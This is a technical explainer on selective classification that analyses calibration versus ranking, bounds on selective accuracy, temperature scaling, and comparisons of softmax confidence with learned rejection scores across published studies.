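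The expected squared error of a score, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, is the sum of three losses. The calibration loss measures how far the scores are from the average accuracy at each score value. The grouping loss measures the hidden variation, which is how far the true probabilities of a right answer spread around that average. The irreducible loss is the randomness that remains even when the true probabilities are known. For the inputs scored 0.8, the grouping loss is 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.12, for a total of 0.16. A calibration test would detect none of this error because the calibration loss is 0.

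The true probability for a single input is generally impossible to estimate, but a tester can find part of the grouping loss by comparing groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs that share a score into regions and estimate the model's accuracy in each. If the model is right on 60% of the inputs scored 0.7 in one region and 80% in another of the same size, the spread between the regions gives a grouping loss of at least 0.01. This is a lower bound because accuracy may also vary within each region. Small samples also produce differences by chance, so the estimator corrects for that bias.

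The method faces the same difficulty as the faulty clause in Theorem 2. With continuous scores, the tester has to put a range of scores into one bin, so some of the variation in the bin comes from differences that the original score recorded. In the counterexample with the uniform score, a single bin from 0 to 1 has a grouping loss of 0.25, although the score itself has none. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate how much grouping loss the binning adds and subtract it.

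*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a language model can also have zero calibration error while its confidence in individual answers differs from the true probability that they are correct, because errors in opposite directions cancel among answers with the same confidence. The paper estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss from the spread of error rates across subgroups.

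### One number or several

Prakash and colleagues describe the theorem as "score-agnostic" and apply it to confidence, entropy, calibrated probabilities, verifier scores and learned rejection scores, among others. That description is right, but the proof doesn't depend on R being a single number. If R were a list of three numbers, or the whole input, the same argument would show that an error-free rule exists if and only if the label is a function of R. The theorem therefore limits what a rule can do with a given amount of information, but doesn't establish how many numbers should carry it.

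A single real number can hold as much information as a list of numbers. Alternating the digits of 0.27 and 0.84 gives 0.2874, and a rule can recover both numbers from it. On a computer, three 16-bit numbers fit into one 64-bit number. A threshold on such a combined number would make little sense, since its size depends mostly on the leading digit of the first component. But the theorem allows any rule, so the combined number and the original list are equivalent for its purposes.

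Keeping several signals can still help if the alternative is to discard some of them. Suppose half of the questions about a tin concern its front and half its back, and, independently, half of the photographs show each side. The model should answer only when the photograph shows the side the question asks about. Knowing just the side in the question, or just the side in the photograph, leaves even odds that the model should answer, but knowing both determines whether it should. A single score computed from both signals, equal to 1 when the sides match and 0 when they don't, also determines this.

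Whenever the full input determines the label, an error-free score exists, because the label is itself a number that depends only on the input. The theorem therefore can't show that scalar scores are inadequate in principle, and it leaves open whether anyone can compute a good one.

For questions with two possible answers, computing an error-free score for correctness is as hard as never making a mistake. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly says yes when asked whether a traffic cone is to the left of a car. If an error-free score showed that this answer was wrong, the system could reply "no". Doing this for every question would make any yes-or-no model perfect. Three of the four benchmarks in their experiments have only two possible answers. With more options, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't by itself identify the right one.

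### When the input itself leaves the label open

Sometimes even the full input is not enough to make the decision without error. Two people could write identical marks, one meaning a 1 and the other a 7. If the model should answer only when its answer would be correct, the right decision depends on which digit the writer meant, and the image doesn't contain that information. No rule based on the image can then be error-free, whether it uses a score or every pixel.

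For the four groups A to D from Chow's problem, the smallest possible share of wrong decisions is 12.8%. The model achieves this by always answering, because it is right at least half the time in every group. Replacing the score with a longer list of measurements from the same input would not lower that share.

A different criterion can remove the problem. The hospital's criterion requires a correctness probability of at least 0.95, so the input determines the label, which is 1 for group A and 0 for the others. The correctness probability is therefore an error-free score, even though 2% of the answers in group A are wrong.

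An error-free score doesn't have to be optimal. The score that ranked B above A and D above C still allowed the best decisions at an abstention cost of 0.15, so it is error-free if the label follows Chow's rule at that cost. Whether a score is error-free therefore depends on the criterion as well as the score, and a designer who invokes the theorem has to specify the criterion.

Testing can't establish that a rule is error-free either. A rule that errs on 0.3% of inputs has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 independent test cases. A test can support only a statistical claim, such as an upper limit on the error rate at a stated level of confidence.

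Prakash and colleagues accept selective prediction, calibration and risk control for their stated statistical targets, provided the validation data are suitably related to the inputs the model meets in use. They object to treating such a statistical guarantee as a verdict on an individual answer. When the model in the three-value example answers only at the high score, a 5% limit on selective risk holds, but one accepted answer in twenty is wrong and has the same score as the other nineteen.

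## Why do real scores fall short of the best possible ordering?

A selective classifier can give wrong answers because its score ranks inputs in the wrong order, or because nothing in the input shows which answers are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an upper bound that assumes neither problem occurs, and try to trace the shortfall to its causes.

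### The perfect-ordering bound

Selective accuracy is the share of answered inputs that the model gets right, or 1 minus the selective risk. Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all inputs and answers a share c of them. However well it chooses, its right answers cannot cover more than a share a of all inputs. Its selective accuracy is therefore at most

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

A classifier that is right on 70% of inputs could in principle make no errors at any coverage up to 70%. At 80% coverage, at least an eighth of its answers must be wrong, because at most 70 of every 80 can be right.

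Rabanser and Papernot call this ceiling the perfect-ordering upper bound. The name is a little misleading, because even an optimal score, which ranks inputs by correctness probability q(x), reaches the bound at every coverage only if every q is 0 or 1. In their appendix, they argue that inputs with q = 1 must make up at least a share a of the total. But a classifier with q = 0.7 on every input is right 70% of the time and has no such inputs. The bound still holds, because it depends only on the number of right answers.

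The selective-classification gap is the bound minus the actual selective accuracy at the same coverage. Since the bound depends on the classifier's accuracy, even a poor classifier can have no gap. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine a stock-market model that is right 40% of the time and gives every right answer a score of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4. Its gap is zero at every coverage. A second model is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.95. Its gap is 0.05 at any coverage up to 95%, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

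### Two sources of the gap

The best ordering's selective accuracy lies between the bound and the actual selective accuracy, so it splits the gap exactly in two:

gap = (bound − best ordering) + (best ordering − actual score).

The first part is the uncertainty about whether this classifier is right that remains even when the input is known. No score computed from the input can reduce it. The second part is the ranking loss, which is zero for an optimal score.

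Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into four groups of equal size, with correctness probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier is right on 70% of inputs overall. Suppose also that its score ranks the 0.6 group above the 0.9 group.

| Coverage | Bound | Best ordering | Actual score | Unpredictable part | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
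| 75% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% coverage, three quarters of the gap comes from the ordering, and a better score could remove that part. At 75% coverage, the model answers both middle groups, so their order no longer matters and a better score could not reduce the gap.

The unpredictable part differs from label noise. If the input determines the correct label but the classifier gets it wrong, then q = 0, and a good enough score would rank that input at the bottom. A weak classifier can therefore have a small gap if its errors are predictable.

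A tester can measure the total gap from marked answers alone, but splitting it requires q, which is almost never known. The tester can still find a lower bound on the ranking loss by comparing two scores for the same classifier. If the second score gives higher selective accuracy at the same coverage, the first score's ranking loss is at least the difference, apart from sampling error, because the best ordering must do at least as well as the second score.

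### The five-term decomposition

Rabanser and Papernot go further and divide the gap into five terms, so that a designer can see what to fix:

- Bayes noise is the error rate that the best possible classifier would have on the answered inputs.
- Approximation error is meant to measure how far the actual classifier falls short of that best classifier on the same inputs.
- Ranking error is the ranking loss defined above.
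- Statistical noise comes from testing on a finite sample.
- A residual term covers imperfect training and distribution shift, along with tied scores and errors in setting the threshold.

Their Theorem 1, which states that the gap is never larger than the sum of the first three terms, is false as printed. It covers two classes, 0 and 1, and η(x) is the probability that the label is 1. The approximation term is the average of |q(x) − η(x)| over the answered inputs. When the classifier predicts 1, its probability of being correct, q(x), equals η(x), so the term is zero however bad the prediction is.

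Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.3 on every input and the classifier always predicts 1. It is right 30% of the time, so the bound at 30% coverage is 1. The actual selective accuracy is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7. The Bayes noise is 0.3, since the best classifier would always predict 0 and err 30% of the time. The approximation term is zero, and so is the ranking term, because every input has the same q. The theorem therefore limits the gap to 0.3, although it is actually 0.7. The longer proof in the appendix uses the same approximation term, so it has the same error. The term can also be too large. If the label is certainly 0 and the classifier predicts 0, the term equals 1, its maximum, even though the prediction is perfect.

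The inequality can be repaired by comparing q(x) with the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x), which is the best classifier's chance of being right, but this makes the ranking term unnecessary. Bayes noise and approximation error then always add up to the selective risk, and the gap can never exceed the selective risk because the bound is at most 1. In the example, the approximation term becomes 0.4 and the sum is 0.7, equal to the gap.

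A tidier version measures the first two terms on the inputs that the best ordering would answer. The three terms then add up to exactly the selective risk, which equals the gap at coverages up to a. For the four groups at 50% coverage, they give the 0.05 and the 0.15 in the table. The share of the 0.05 that is Bayes noise depends on whether a better classifier could have got those inputs right.

Rabanser and Papernot give the statistical term as a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the test set and 1 − δ is the confidence level. This term is the same at every coverage, but the uncertainty in selective accuracy depends on how many inputs the model answers. With 1,000 test inputs and a selective accuracy of 0.95, the standard error is about one percentage point at 50% coverage and about three at 5%. Setting the threshold on a sample also adds an error in coverage, typically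 about 1.6 percentage points for a target of 50% and 1,000 validation inputs.

### What changes the gap in experiments

In experiments that don't rely on the theorem, Rabanser and Papernot change one feature of the problem at a time and measure the area between the bound and the actual curve over all coverages. This is called the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, or E-AURC.

"Two moons" is an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Adding noise spread the crescents into each other and widened the gap between the real scores and the best possible ordering. Replacing logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, with a small neural network narrowed it. In versions of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections with fresh human labels, selective accuracy was lower on images with noisier labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100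 classes, the gap area was 0.086 for a small convolutional network, 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50, the largest of the three.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The score was the softmax confidence of the answer's first token. The 12-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap area than the 4-billion-parameter model on both tests, which they attribute to its greater capacity.

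A change in accuracy could produce much of this effect, since E-AURC depends on accuracy even when the score is random. A random score has selective accuracy equal to the model's overall accuracy, a, at every coverage. Its E-AURC is the area between the bound and that flat line, which is a ln(1/a). This is 0.09 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time and 0.35 for one that is right half the time. Galil and colleagues warn that E-AURC is sensitive to accuracy. The last column below applies the formula to the Gemma results.

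| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

The measured area fell by 20% on ARC-Challenge and 23% on MMLU, while a random score's area would have fallen by 21% and 29%. Both models' scores are far better than random, but the smaller area is no evidence that the larger model is better at ranking its answers.

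Rabanser and Papernot sorted MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the smaller Gemma model, the gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Gemma probably also gets the low-agreement questions wrong more often, so label noise may not explain the whole difference.

### Why recalibration usually leaves the ranking alone

Recalibrating a score with any strictly increasing function keeps the inputs in the same order, as squaring the ten scores did earlier, so the gap stays the same at every coverage. The 40% stock-market model has badly calibrated scores, since answers scored 0.6 are always right, but its gap is zero and would stay zero if the scores were corrected. The 95% model is perfectly calibrated but still has a gap.

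Some calibration methods create ties because they use functions that are flat in places. Isotonic regression, for example, fits the best function that never decreases. When the score swaps the two middle groups, the higher-scored group has an accuracy of 0.6 and the lower-scored one 0.9, so isotonic regression gives both the value 0.75. If the model then chooses among the tied inputs at random, selective accuracy at 50% coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.875. Rabanser and Papernot are therefore not quite right that isotonic regression leaves the gap unchanged. If the two groups were already in the correct order, merging them would lower selective accuracy from 0.95 to 0.875. The usual objection to histogram binning, which replaces every score in a range with one value, is that it can lose correct ordering in this way.

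Rabanser's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the paper, recommended some forms of binning to improve the ranking. It also recommended vector scaling, which transforms the logits separately for each class. The paper advises against both, citing work from 2024 in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC.

### How temperature scaling reorders inputs

Temperature scaling changes the ranking because softmax confidence depends on several gaps between logits. Let d_j be the top logit minus the logit of another class j. At temperature T, the softmax confidence is

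1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j/T)),

summed over the other classes. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, the temperature decides how much each gap counts. At very low temperatures the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the ranking follows the lead of the top class over the runner-up. At very high temperatures it follows the average gap.

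An input with logits (2, 0, 0) has gaps of 2 and 2 between the top logit and the others, while an input with logits (1.5, 0, −5) has gaps of 1.5 and 6.5. The second input has the larger average gap but the closer runner-up.

| Temperature | Confidence for (2, 0, 0) | Confidence for (1.5, 0, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.817 |
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.953 |

A pair swaps order whenever its two confidence curves cross at a temperature between 1 and the chosen one. The curves in this example cross at about 0.72, so every temperature below that reverses their original order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but the chosen temperature doesn't have to hit the crossing point to cause a swap. How many pairs swap has to be measured.

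Temperature scaling made almost no difference to the measured gap. The thesis gives the full results for CIFAR-100. Calibration error here means expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Self-adaptive training adjusts the training labels during training, and the ensemble averages five separately trained networks.

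| Network | Method | Gap area | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Softmax confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| | Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax confidence | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.026 |
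| WideResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The small network is the clearest case, because temperature scaling removed nearly all of its calibration error but only 0.001 of its gap area. The ensemble results are harder to interpret. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensemble's smaller gap to better ranking, but an ensemble also gives different answers from a single network and is often more accurate, which can reduce the area by itself. Keeping one network's answers and using the ensemble only to score them would separate the two effects.

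### Conflicting findings on calibration

Galil and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about temperature scaling after testing 523 classifiers on ImageNet. They found that it usually improved AUROC and selective accuracy as well as calibration. AUROC tended to rise for models given a temperature below 1, which makes them more confident, and to fall for those given one above 1.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of their evidence concerns methods that change how the network is trained, such as label smoothing, which trains it towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class, and mixup, which trains it on blends of two images. They compared five such methods with ordinary training on four networks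 for CIFAR-10, and average AUROC was lower with the calibration method in all twenty comparisons. For ResNet110, it fell from 0.908 to 0.869 with mixup and to 0.819 with label smoothing, but barely changed with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight.

One explanation is that these methods lower average confidence to match accuracy without keeping right and wrong answers apart. The damage varies along the curve, however. A threshold that accepted 95% of ResNet110's right answers also accepted 45% of its wrong ones after ordinary training, but 41% after mixup. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same general problem with many calibration methods and with methods for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes.

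These results are consistent with the argument about increasing functions, because retraining produces a new classifier with new logits and can change the ranking in either direction. The disagreement is about temperature scaling, which Zhu and colleagues say cannot improve error detection. The choice of temperature may explain part of this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, and correcting overconfidence takes a temperature above 1, where Galil and colleagues also found that AUROC tended to fall. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may also allow more reordering than CIFAR-10's 10 classes.

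Good calibration does not reliably indicate good ranking across models either. Across all 523 classifiers, those with higher AUROC tended to have lower calibration error (rank correlation −0.44). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but 0.76 among 28 XCiT models, where those that ranked their answers better were usually worse calibrated.

### Looking for ranking loss directly

Rabanser and Papernot also trained a second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. They reason that if the second network predicts errors better than softmax confidence does, the confidence score is missing useful information. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly grew during training. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over softmax confidence grew considerably, with or without temperature scaling, but its advantage over self-adaptive training and the ensemble did not. On a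 dataset of 196 car models, it had little advantage over the ensemble but a larger one over the other methods.

A large advantage does not prove that the ranking is poor, although they treat it as proof. They measure the advantage in squared error, which a second network can reduce just by correcting the calibration. The 40% stock-market model ranks its answers perfectly, but its scores have a squared error of 0.16, which a second network could bring to zero without changing the order. Temperature scaling ought to guard against this, but in the table above it reduced the calibration error of ResNet-18, the network also used in this experiment, only from 0.052 to 0.045. A more direct test would use the second network's output as the score for the same answers and compare selective risk at equal coverage.

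## How well do softmax confidence, entropy and learned rejection scores work in classifiers?

A tester can compare two scores fairly by keeping the classifier's answers fixed, setting both scores to the same coverage and counting the errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in 2017 with softmax confidence and a score based on dropout, which switches off random units in a network. For the dropout score, they ran each image through the network many times with different units off and treated a large variance in the probability of the most likely class as low confidence.

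Softmax confidence and dropout variance had nearly identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, softmax confidence was clearly better. At 60% coverage, its selective risk was 10%, against more than 20% for dropout variance. It also takes far less compute, because it needs only one pass through the network.

Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for this success. They pointed to a network trained on handwritten digits, in which units in a late layer responded much more strongly when the network correctly classified a digit as an 8 than when it did so incorrectly. They also thought it reasonable to assume that the best results would require training the classifier and the rejection rule together, which they tried two years later.

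### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a network that learns what to answer and when to answer at the same time. A shared body processes the image and feeds three outputs, or heads:

- The prediction head gives the class probabilities.
- The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, which serves as the score.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training.

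The designer chooses a target coverage c before training. For a set of training images with classification losses ℓ, the selective loss is the average of ℓ weighted by g, so an image with a low g counts for little. The network could make this loss small by giving nearly every image a low g. To prevent that, the training objective adds a penalty when the average of g falls below c:

Σ gℓ / Σ g + 32 × max(0, c − average g)².

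The total objective gives equal weight to this sum and to the auxiliary head's ordinary loss over all the images. Without the auxiliary head, the network would focus on a fraction c of the images before its body had learned useful features, and would tend to pick the wrong ones.

Suppose that c is 0.8 and that four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0.

| g for the four images | Average g | Selective loss | Penalty | Sum |
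|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

Completely dropping the hard image lowers the selective loss but raises the penalty by more. Raising g on the three easy images meets the target with almost no increase in loss, so training pushes g up on those images.

The average of g during training doesn't determine the network's coverage, the share of new images it will answer. Networks trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77% of test images when they answered only if g exceeded 0.5. Softmax confidence missed the 70% target by more, with 60% coverage when its threshold was set on the training images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on separate images, which need no labels. By their bound, using 5,000 such images puts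 the true coverage within two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

The comparison of SelectiveNet with softmax confidence and dropout variance used the same VGG-16 design for the body of every network. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. The table shows selective risks in per cent.

| Dataset | Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax confidence | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
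| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.92 |
| | 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| | 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| | 90% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| | 80% | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 90% | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| | 80% | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

SelectiveNet had the lowest risk in every row except SVHN at 95% coverage, where the methods tied. Some of its large relative improvements are based on few images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, it made about 22 errors at 70% coverage, compared with 29. The difference at 90% coverage is better evidence, with about 219 errors compared with 260.

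Each coverage target also needs its own network. When Geifman and El-Yaniv trained for 90% coverage and then set the threshold for 70%, the selective risk was 0.51%, compared with 0.42% for softmax confidence. Results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance. A hospital that adjusts its threshold from month to month would lose some of the benefit or have to retrain.

The comparison also changes both the classifier and the score, because SelectiveNet's training gives less weight to images it is likely to withhold. In a two-dimensional map of its internal features, withheld images from different classes were mixed together, while an ordinary network kept them fairly well separated. The lower risk could therefore come mostly from better answers on the remaining images rather than from the selection head.

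### When a classifier's own score fails

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) makes a theoretical case for a separate score, using a one-dimensional example in which no threshold on the classifier's own score produces the right decisions. In a numerical version of that example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the classifier can only pick a cut-off and answer "positive" above it.

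| Input | Label | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Positive or negative with equal probability | Abstain |
| 4 to 6 | Always negative | Answer |
| 6 to 10 | Always positive | Answer |

The best cut-off is 6, and the classifier's natural confidence score is an input's distance from it. This score is misleading here, because the classifier is always right just either side of 6, where its confidence is lowest, and right only half the time at 0, where its confidence is highest.

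If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.2, the best rule is to abstain below 4, which gives an expected loss of 0.08. A threshold on the distance gives an expected loss of at least 0.20, and it achieves 0.20 only by answering everything or abstaining on everything.

This is an argument only against reusing the classifier's own score. Thresholding a single number can still give the best rule, whether that number is the input itself, with a threshold of 4, or the correctness probability. The classifier's score fails here because it is restricted to a straight line, which can't be near zero on the whole noisy stretch and also change sign at 6. A flexible network could output even odds below 4 and near certainty above it, and its softmax confidence would then work.

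Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, summarise the argument as showing that confidence-based abstention is generally suboptimal unless the learned predictor is the Bayes classifier. This condition has to require correct probabilities as well as the best labels, because in the example the cut-off at 6 already gives the best possible label for every input, but the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

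Cortes and colleagues then trained a classifier and a separate rejection function together on seven small datasets. Both were kernel methods, which fit a fairly simple function to a transformed version of the input. The baseline was a classifier trained for abstention, with a threshold on its own confidence. When the penalty for abstaining was 0.25, the joint method had a lower average penalty on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the average penalty fell from 0.158 to 0.043. When both methods abstained on about 5% of the points, the baseline was wrong on 13.5% of all points and the joint method on 3.0%.

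The gains were uneven. On the liver dataset, the joint method abstained on 98% of points and still had a slightly higher loss than the baseline. The published figures for the pima dataset can't all be right, because abstaining on 70% of points with a penalty of 0.25 each already adds 0.175 to the average loss, more than the stated total of 0.171. These tests show that a separate rejection function can help simple classifiers. Deep networks are much more flexible, so they may need it less.

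### What a learned rejection score is aiming for

Designers train a classifier that can abstain by minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that a low value also means a low penalty for errors and abstentions. They can't minimise the penalty directly because it jumps when a decision changes. Mao and colleagues study which surrogates guarantee this link for a limited family of models. In their two-stage method, the designer trains an ordinary classifier, freezes it, and then trains a function that gives each input a rejection score. The model abstains when that score is at least as high as the top class score.

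Let t be the extra number minus the top class score. In the version that Mao and colleagues tested, the expected loss on an input with correctness probability q is

(1 − q) e^(−t) + c e^t,

where c is the cost of abstaining. The minimum is at t = ½ ln((1 − q)/c). This is positive exactly when the probability of an error exceeds c, so the method reproduces Chow's rule. It also falls steadily as q rises, which makes −t an optimal score. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned score would end up ranking inputs in the same order as an accurate softmax confidence.

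Deep Gamblers, a 2019 method, adds an "abstain" class and trains the network like a gambler who may keep part of the stake. The loss is −log(s + r/o), where s is the probability on the true class, r is the probability on abstaining, and o is a payoff chosen by the designer. For payoffs between 1 and 2, the ideal network has a score 1 − r of (oq − 1)/(o − 1), or zero if q, the probability that its prediction is correct, is below 1/o. Above 1/o the score rises with q, so the ideal score also ranks inputs by their probability of being classified correctly.

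A learned score can therefore beat softmax confidence only because real training falls short of the ideal, and experiments have to show which score suffers less. The tests by Mao and colleagues don't settle this. Their two-stage method had the lowest cost on all three datasets they used, but both rivals were also learned abstention methods:

| Dataset | Cost of abstaining on everything | Two-stage method | Rival from 2020 | Rival from 2022 |
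|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 3.22% | 4.48% | 3.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 9.54% | 10.40% | 14.99% |
| SVHN | 3% | 0.93% | 1.61% | 2.16% |

On CIFAR-100, the 2022 method incurred almost exactly the same penalty as never answering. The table doesn't include a threshold on softmax confidence. Mao and colleagues rely on the 2022 work for the claim that such thresholds typically do worse.

### Learned scores against softmax confidence

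*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) included softmax confidence. The paper's own method gives an input a low score if copies of the network saved late in training disagree with the final network's answer. The paper also tested self-adaptive training, which begins with the given labels and later mixes the network's own predictions into the targets. If the target for the labelled class falls to 0.6, for example, the remaining 0.4 becomes a weight on the "abstain" class. The network learns to abstain on images when its own predictions give the label a low probability.

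The entries show the coverage, in per cent, that each method reached at a selective risk of about 1% or 0.5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 1% | SVHN, 0.5% | Cats vs. Dogs, 1% | Cats vs. Dogs, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of saved copies | 86.4 | 75.9 | 96.3 | 88.1 | 93.1 | 85.7 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.1 | 76.0 | 95.7 | 87.9 | 93.6 | 86.0 |
| Deep Gamblers | 85.5 | 75.2 | 94.8 | 86.4 | 92.6 | 85.3 |
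| SelectiveNet | 84.4 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 86.0 | 92.2 | 84.8 |
| Dropout variance | 79.9 | 72.0 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 70.1 |
| Softmax confidence | 79.1 | 71.2 | 93.5 | 70.0 | 86.9 | 68.4 |

Softmax confidence comes last in every column. But measuring coverage at a fixed risk makes the differences look large, because the risk-coverage curves are nearly flat at low risk. In the 2019 tests on SVHN, lowering coverage from 85% to 80% reduced the selective risk of softmax confidence only from 0.70% to 0.61%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in risk can therefore correspond to many points of coverage.

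The agreement score is the most informative result because the method needs no change to training, so its lead over softmax confidence should come from better ranking rather than a better classifier. If so, softmax confidence ranked predictions less well than was possible on these datasets. The other three leading methods change how the network learns, so their gains could come from better ranking or a better classifier, as in the original SelectiveNet comparison.

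In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of training from the effect of the learned rejection score. They trained networks with a selection head or an "abstain" class as the methods' designers intended, then ignored the learned score and applied the threshold to the same network's class probabilities. This improved the results on every dataset and at every coverage they tested. They concluded that the newer methods had done well because their training produced classifiers that generalise better, not because of their selection mechanisms.

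### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Earlier comparisons had used at most ten datasets, mostly of images. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. To make results comparable across easy and hard datasets, they divided each method's selective risk by the risk of always guessing the most common class on the same answered inputs, so lower values are better.

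The table shows the reported averages for the two best and two worst methods. The ensemble's score is the average of its networks' softmax confidences. Regression and SELE are the learned scores that Franc and colleagues proposed.

| Classes | Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Ensemble | 0.485 | 0.365 | 25% |
| | Softmax confidence | 0.488 | 0.363 | 26% |
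| | Regression | 0.544 | 0.529 | 3% |
| | Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | 8% |
| More than two | Ensemble | 0.182 | 0.117 | 36% |
| | Softmax confidence | 0.197 | 0.127 | 36% |
| | SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 | 14% |
| | Regression | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |

With more than two classes, the ensemble is already ahead at 99% coverage, where the models answer almost everything. Abstaining more often then reduces both figures by the same proportion, so the ensemble's advantage seems to come mainly from more accurate answers rather than a better ranking. However, averages over many datasets can hide exceptions.

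Regression and SELE are both guaranteed to produce the optimal order under ideal conditions, but their results show that this guarantee doesn't ensure low risk in practice. Both methods use half of the training data for the classifier and the other half for the score, which probably explains part of their higher risk at 99% coverage. The split doesn't explain why regression gained so little from abstaining.

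In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues also scored the ensemble by average softmax confidence and by entropy. Average softmax confidence ranked first at every coverage, while entropy was significantly worse than the leading methods at least once. This is a little surprising, because the average ignores disagreement between networks. If one network gives 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", their average confidence is still 0.9. On inputs like the training data, such confident disagreements may be too rare to matter much.

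Most differences between methods were not statistically significant. Depending on the coverage and the number of classes, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because a test of all pairs of 18 methods makes 153 comparisons and requires stronger evidence for each difference. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet each fell significantly behind the leaders at least once. SelectiveNet did not fall significantly behind when softmax confidence replaced its learned score, which is what Feng and colleagues would predict. But a version of SelectiveNet trained with an extra entropy term did, even with softmax confidence as the score.

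Nearly all the methods declined to answer more often on inputs from the rarer class. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods more than halved that class's share among the answered inputs. With these methods, if bad loans were 20% of applications, they would be less than 10% of those the model decided. SelectiveNet reduced the share to 0.375 of its original value. Two methods designed for imbalanced data kept it almost unchanged.

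This imbalance can occur without a ranking error, because even an optimal score places members of the rarer class lower if they are harder to recognise. It can still be a problem for the people who receive the withheld cases, since they may come to treat an abstention as a sign of a bad applicant.

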